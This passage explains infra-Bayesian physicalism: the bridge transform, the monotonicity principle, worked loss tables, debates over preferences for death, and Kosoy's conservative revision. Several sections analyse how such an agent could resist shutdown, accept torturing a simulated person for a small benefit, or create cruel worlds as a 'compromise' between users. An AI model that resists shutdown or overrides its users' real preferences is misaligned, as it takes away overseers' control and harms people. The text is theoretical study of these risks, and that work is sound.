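The theory must also specify which programs a universe runs. Philosophers disagree about whether this question has an objective answer even for a single object. John Searle argued that a wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in them matches the structure of a word processor. Rescorla (2016), in *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, holds that a system implements a computational model only if it reliably moves between computational states as the model's instructions require. A pattern found in a wall after the fact would probably fail this test. Schweizer (2019), in *Computation in Physical Systems*, instead treats computational descriptions as interpretations that people adopt for practical purposes.

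If Schweizer is right, an agent's loss depends on somebody's choice of interpretation. The bridge transform is closer to Rescorla's view, since it requires physical events to vary with the program's output. Searle's wall doesn't run the word processor if its molecules would move the same way whatever the word processor's output was. However, the transform takes this dependence from a hypothesis, which is an agent's belief about the world. Two agents with different beliefs about mathematics may therefore disagree about which programs run, even if they agree about all the physical facts.

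For example, if a hypothesis assumes that 7,919 is prime, a program that checks this counts as running in every universe the hypothesis allows. Kosoy and Appel reply that the agent is part of the universe, so if it has learned that 7,919 is prime, its memory physically records the fact, which makes the fact manifest. A second agent that knows about the first should agree. They say only that such facts may be objective in some sense, and they leave the formal theory to future work. The reply doesn't cover universes that contain neither the agent nor anything else that records the fact.

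### Missing learning guarantees

Even under these assumptions, there is little assurance that a physicalist agent would perform well. Kosoy told Filan that the original work proved no bounds on the agent's losses. Kosoy expected to be able to prove a simple one for an agent that can find out which universe it is in through an experiment that adds almost nothing to its losses. Such an agent should do about as well as one that knew the answer from the start. The original work also didn't define a specific prior over physicalist hypotheses, though Kosoy thinks a version of the Solomonoff prior would be easy to construct. The difficulty of computing the best policy depends on which prior is used.

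Experiments in the real world can be harmful or, like dropping the anvil, fatal. Kosoy has since argued that for this reason, no agent can be sure of learning about the physical universe in general. Kosoy instead proposes guaranteeing that an agent with enough computing power will learn about mathematics and then plan well given its prior beliefs about physics.

This guarantee would have to ignore the side effects of the agent's own computing while it learns, because an agent that tried to avoid them might never run the calculations it needs. The guarantee therefore wouldn't cover cases like Soares's Heating Up game, in which the heat from a long calculation destroys the prizes. Kosoy hopes that ignoring side effects will be safe enough if the agent receives no outside observations during this stage, since it would have little chance to learn how to attack other systems. But the agent could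 still overheat the computer it runs on without knowing anything about the outside world.

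## Why death must be the worst outcome in the original physicalist theory, and how a revision avoids it

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021), the bridge transform determines which programs a universe runs. It can establish that a program runs, but never that it doesn't. If an agent dislikes a program, the worst case is always that the universe already runs it, and the agent can do nothing to improve that case. Only a preference for more programs to run can affect the agent's choices. Kosoy and Appel therefore require that running more programs never increases the loss, which they call the monotonicity principle.

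### Why dislikes make no difference

In the lamp example from the previous section, the highest probability that the program does not run is 0.7. The highest probability that it does run is 1, because a hidden process might be running it. Suppose the robot can keep that lamp or replace it with an ordinary one whose colour is unrelated to the program.

| | Original lamp | Ordinary lamp |
|---|---|---|
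| Highest probability that the program doesn't run | 0.7 | 1 |
| Highest probability that the program runs | 1 | 1 |

If the robot has a loss of 10 whenever the program doesn't run, its worst expected loss is 7 with the original lamp and 10 with the replacement, so it keeps the original. If it has a loss of 10 whenever the program does run, its worst expected loss is 10 with either lamp, so it has no reason to replace the original, although anyone else who disliked the program would have a reason to.

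A more detailed description of the world might always reveal such a hidden process. Kosoy told Filan that, as far as a physicalist agent knows, something smaller than quantum fields might encode many suffering humans. Kosoy and Appel want a finer description to narrow the agent's uncertainty without contradicting what it already believed. A finer description that revealed a program would contradict a coarser one that had ruled it out.

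### The red room and the green room

Kosoy illustrates the principle with a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. It has no memory, so it can't experience going from one to the other. Let R be the program that calculates its action after seeing the red room, and G the program that does so for the green room. The universe may run neither program, one of them, or both. (This leaves out partial cases, such as a universe that settles whether R and G give the same output without settling what either output is.) The monotonicity principle imposes four inequalities on the loss L:

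- L(neither) ≥ L(R only)
- L(neither) ≥ L(G only)
- L(R only) ≥ L(both)
- L(G only) ≥ L(both)

Running neither program must therefore be the worst outcome, and running both must be the best, though ties are possible. The principle doesn't determine which room is better or by how much. For example, the loss could start at 10 and fall by 4 for the red room and by 7 for the green room, giving −1 if the universe runs both. Kosoy and Appel's construction instead counts only the best experience, so the loss for both would be 3, the same as for the green room alone.

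A designer who ignores the principle still gets an agent that obeys it. Kosoy and Appel prove that the agent acts as if each outcome had the highest loss among that outcome and all the outcomes in which the universe runs more. Suppose the designer thinks the green room is worse than no experience at all:

| What the universe runs | Designer's loss | Loss the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 9 |
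| R only | 2 | 6 |
| G only | 9 | 9 |
| Both | 6 | 6 |

The agent sees no difference between the green room and nothing. It also prefers both rooms to neither, which reverses the designer's ranking.

### What the principle implies for goals

For a selfish agent, death means that the universe stops running its program on any further history. No outcome can be worse than that. An extra copy of the agent can never make things worse either, however unpleasant the copy's experiences are. If the agent cares about other things, no outcome can be worse than the destruction of everything it cares about, and extra copies of the part of the world that matters to it can never make things worse. It can't regard any world as worse than nothing, so it can never object to creating another world that has no contact with this one.

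Filan gave the example of one program that is a happy person and another that is a person who wishes not to exist. A physicalist agent can't want the first program to run and the second not to. But it can prefer a world with only the happy person to a world with only the unhappy one, because neither world runs everything the other does. It would therefore have a reason to replace a miserable life with a pleasant one, but no reason to prevent a miserable life if nothing would replace it.

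Kosoy and Appel remark that the principle makes it harder to get a selfish agent to shut down. In their construction, shutdown is as bad as the worst thing that could have happened afterwards. Subtracting a constant from every loss doesn't change this, so Martin and colleagues' way of making AIXI prefer death wouldn't work on a selfish physicalist agent.

The principle still leaves ways to make shutdown acceptable. A designer could assign a loss of 0 to every history in which the robot presses its own off switch at the end of the year, whatever happens afterwards. The robot would then press the switch to guarantee the lowest loss, but it would have no preference about whether the computer stopped. A robot whose loss depends on the floor can also accept permanent shutdown when another machine will do the work.

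### Four responses

Kosoy told Filan that the principle was the "weirdest and most controversial" part of the theory. People can easily imagine lives and worlds they consider worse than nothing, and such preferences don't seem incoherent. Kosoy and Appel considered four responses.

The response they found most plausible is that perfect physicalists must obey the principle but humans aren't perfect physicalists. Our ancestors didn't need to be, and people took many centuries to stop treating human minds as metaphysically special. A theory of human preferences might then have to describe agents that treat their own point of view as special while living in a physical universe. Its hypotheses might also have to predict which of several copies "I" will be. This explains why people violate the principle but doesn't by itself specify what an AI serving them should do.

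Kosoy later outlined an answer using what Kosoy calls transcartesian agents. Each of the AI's hypotheses specifies what the user does and observes, and the loss can be any function of that record. If a warehouse manager would rather die than live in agony, the AI's loss can rank those outcomes the same way. But each hypothesis again needs a bridge rule, this time for the user, so the AI may believe it is in a simulation when an ordinary physicalist agent would not. Kosoy replies that the user would find the same hypothesis convincing, so the AI and the user would at least agree. They could still both be wrong and act on the mistake.

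Another response is that the formalism is wrong. A theory that can't represent an apparently coherent preference does look incomplete. A simple repair is to keep only the members of the bridge transform's set in which the universe runs as few computations as the hypothesis allows. Kosoy and Appel knew of this repair in 2021 but objected that coarse and fine descriptions of the same world would no longer agree, which they expected to damage the agent's ability to learn.

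A third possibility is to keep the principle and explain apparent preferences for death through beliefs. An agent has never died, so it can't be certain that what looks like death will be the end. The anvil problem supports this premise, because the agent's past observations can't rule out a continuation. Suppose true death has a loss of 10, continuing in pain has a loss of 8, and the agent gives probability p to an afterlife with a loss of 2. Dying then has an expected loss of 10(1 − p) + 2p, which is below 8 if p is above 0.25.

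But this requires a fairly confident belief in a good afterlife. If the agent knows only that p is between 0 and 0.5, it plans for the worst case, p = 0, and avoids dying. The explanation also seems wrong for people who would choose death over agony while expecting no experience afterwards. An AI that inferred their goals this way would attribute to them a belief they don't have.

The last response is to accept the principle and its consequences. One argument for this is that evolution gave people intense aversions to pain because pain usually signals a threat to survival or reproduction, but in unusual cases those aversions can outweigh the wish to survive. On this view, evolution with unlimited computing power would not have produced creatures that ever preferred not to exist. This may explain why people sometimes have that preference, but it doesn't show that the preference is mistaken.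 A designer who wants an AI to help people presumably wants it to respect the preferences they actually have.

One critic of infra-Bayesianism illustrates the downside of accepting the principle with an example. An agent can get a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing them for a hundred years. The agent plans for the worst, so it assumes that parts of the universe it hasn't observed, such as the insides of quarks, already contain huge numbers of exact copies of that torture. It doesn't assume that they contain copies of the child enjoying the ice cream, because that would be good.

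Suppose the harm grows with the square root of the number of copies. If there are already a million, one more raises the harm from 1,000 to 1,000.0005, whereas the first would have raised it from 0 to 1. If the agent assumes enough copies exist, the extra harm is smaller than the benefit of the ice cream, so it accepts the trade. The critic argues that this problem doesn't depend on physicalism, since any infra-Bayesian agent could face it if each additional exact copy of an experience matters less than the last.

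Kosoy replied that the argument also depends on the agent being so uncertain that it thinks anything might be simulated somewhere. An infra-Bayesian agent with stronger beliefs about unobserved parts of the universe could therefore avoid the trade. The physicalist theory assumes this much uncertainty because doing so gives hypotheses convenient mathematical properties when the agent moves to a finer description. Kosoy conjectures that these properties are important for learning, but nobody knows whether they are necessary.

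### How far an AI would depart from its user's wishes

Kosoy and Appel also considered how much harm the principle would do in practice. In their toy model, a user has a loss function for the history of a cellular automaton, such as the Game of Life. An AI learns this function and acts on its physicalist version. They argue that in all probable scenarios the result would be close to the best possible for the user.

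Kosoy and Appel identify two exceptions. The first is when the AI must choose between the destruction of everything and a future that the user considers even worse. The AI would choose the worse future, but they think something must already have gone terribly wrong if those are the only options. The second is when the AI creates several disconnected worlds, some good and some bad. It usually has no incentive to do this, because it could use the resources for a bad world to create a good one.

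A footnote to *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* describes an AI that serves several users and might compromise by creating a separate world for each. Suppose Bob's world has a loss of 2 by Bob's standards, but Alice's world contains atrocities against a copy of Bob. Bob might assign the two worlds together a loss of 50. If the AI counts only the best world for each user, it assigns them a loss of 2 on Bob's behalf, so it considers the compromise excellent and has an incentive to make it.

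The estimate seems reasonable for an AI with one user and full control over what it creates. It is less reassuring if other people are also running programs, because the AI has no reason to switch off a cruel simulation on someone else's computers unless it can use those computers for something better. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that they may have overlooked other failures and that the question needs more careful analysis. They expect the problem to be milder for an AI that imitates people instead of learning a loss function from them.

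In a review about a year later, Kosoy still considered the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. Every solution Kosoy knew of required accepting a strange philosophical claim. But Kosoy had found no new problems with the theory and still regarded it as the best guess about naturalized induction, the problem of how an agent can learn about a world that contains the agent.

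### The conservative bridge transform

Kosoy has since developed a version of the theory without the monotonicity principle. It assumes that a program doesn't run unless the hypothesis contains a reason why it must. The original transform describes each possibility with a computational universe y, a physical state x, and the set α of computational universes that the physical facts leave open. The new one, which Kosoy calls the conservative bridge transform, works as follows:

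1. Apply the original transform to get a set of distributions over y, α and x.
2. Rank these distributions by the information order. Moving probability from a set α to a larger set that contains it takes a distribution higher in this order, and so does adding probability. A larger α means that the physical facts settle less, so the universe runs fewer computations.
3. Keep only the maximal distributions, which have no other distribution above them.
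4. For each one, replace y with other members of α, as in the second test of the original transform, and include the results.
5. Include all mixtures of these distributions and all versions with some probability removed.

Step 3 removes the hidden processes. In the two-room example, suppose the physical world records the action the agent would take in the red room, but nothing depends on what it would do in the green room. The original transform allows two possibilities, that the universe runs only R or that it runs both programs. The maximal distributions include only the first. With the designer's losses from the earlier table, the results for all four worlds are as follows:

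| Programs on which the physical world depends | Worst loss, original transform | Worst loss, conservative transform |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 9 | 5 |
| R only | 6 | 2 |
| G only | 9 | 9 |
| Both | 6 | 6 |

The conservative transform reproduces the designer's losses exactly. The agent now prefers having no experience to seeing only the green room, and prefers seeing only the red room to seeing both. None of the four inequalities has to hold.

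Death can therefore come anywhere in the ranking, and the designer again has to choose where. The designer can also combine the experiences of several copies more freely. Suppose one copy has a loss of 4 and another, with different experiences, has a loss of 9. Averaging the losses gives 6.5, so creating the second copy makes the outcome worse than having the first copy alone. The monotonicity principle rules out this average, but the revised theory allows it.

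The revision also gives an agent a reason, absent from the original theory, to be careful about what it simulates. To predict how someone would react to being tortured, an agent might run a detailed simulation of that person's brain. If running that program counts as a loss, the agent can instead use a rough rule to conclude that the experience would be terrible. But too much caution could stop the agent from running the computations it needs to learn. One suggestion is to ignore the harm from simulations that run on a single trusted computer. This would make learning easier but would remove the protection where the agent does most of its thinking.

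### What the revision keeps and what it loses

In the revised theory, a hypothesis is a set of distributions over y and α that meets two conditions. The computational universe y must belong to α, and the hypothesis must still allow the result when another member of α replaces y. Under the second condition, for example, a hypothesis can't assign certainty to 7 × 9 = 63 unless the universe computes 7 × 9 somewhere.

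The conservative transform provably always produces a hypothesis of this kind. Treating the manifest facts as the physical state and applying the transform again gives the same hypothesis. The transform can also produce every hypothesis that meets the two conditions, including ones in which certain programs definitely don't run. Mixing two valid hypotheses gives another valid one, and so does keeping only the distributions they share.

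The theory also handles dependencies between programs sensibly. Suppose the storeroom computer runs a cleaning program only if a safety check returns 0. A hypothesis that describes this must count the safety check as running, because its result can be inferred from the physical world. If the check had more than two possible results, the universe might run it only partially, determining whether the result was 0 but not which other value it took.

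The main drawback of the conservative transform is that new information can contradict what the agent already believed. For example, a program might output 0 or 1 in a world with only one possible physical state. If the hypothesis allows either output, the transform implies that the program certainly doesn't run. If the agent then learns that the output is 1, the transform implies that the program certainly runs, although nothing physical has changed. If running the program has a loss of 9 and not running it has a loss of 5, the agent's worst expected loss rises from 5 to 9. Under the original transform, the worst expected loss is 9 in both cases, and learning more in this way can never increase it.

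Coarse and fine descriptions can disagree in the same way. Suppose a coarse description treats the robot's computer as a warm box whose temperature doesn't depend on the program's output, while a finer one includes electric charges that do depend on it. The conservative transform implies that the program doesn't run under the coarse description but does run under the finer one. The original transform avoids this contradiction by leaving open whether the program runs under the coarse description. Kosoy and Appel expected an agent to need this agreement between descriptions in order to learn.

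The disagreement may matter less than this example suggests, because an agent normally considers many hypotheses. If it gives the coarse and fine descriptions equal weight, its expected loss is 7, halfway between 5 and 9, so it still accounts for the chance that the program runs. But this helps only if its prior gives the finer description enough weight. An agent with only coarse hypotheses would be certain that no hidden process was running the program.

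Nobody has yet proved that a physicalist agent using either transform will learn well, so it isn't clear how serious the loss is. Some of Kosoy's work on quantum mechanics also relies on the monotonicity principle, and it may need new proofs under the revised theory. Another open problem is to find reasonable requirements that only one bridge transform can meet, which could show whether the conservative transform is the right replacement.

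Kosoy thinks the original asymmetry still limits learning. An agent can learn that a program runs, but it can't confidently learn that a program doesn't run. Under the revised theory, a designer can make a robot prefer permanent shutdown to some other futures. But the robot's conclusion that nothing will run its program after a box crushes the computer would depend partly on the transform's assumption that no hidden copy exists, which no observation can confirm.
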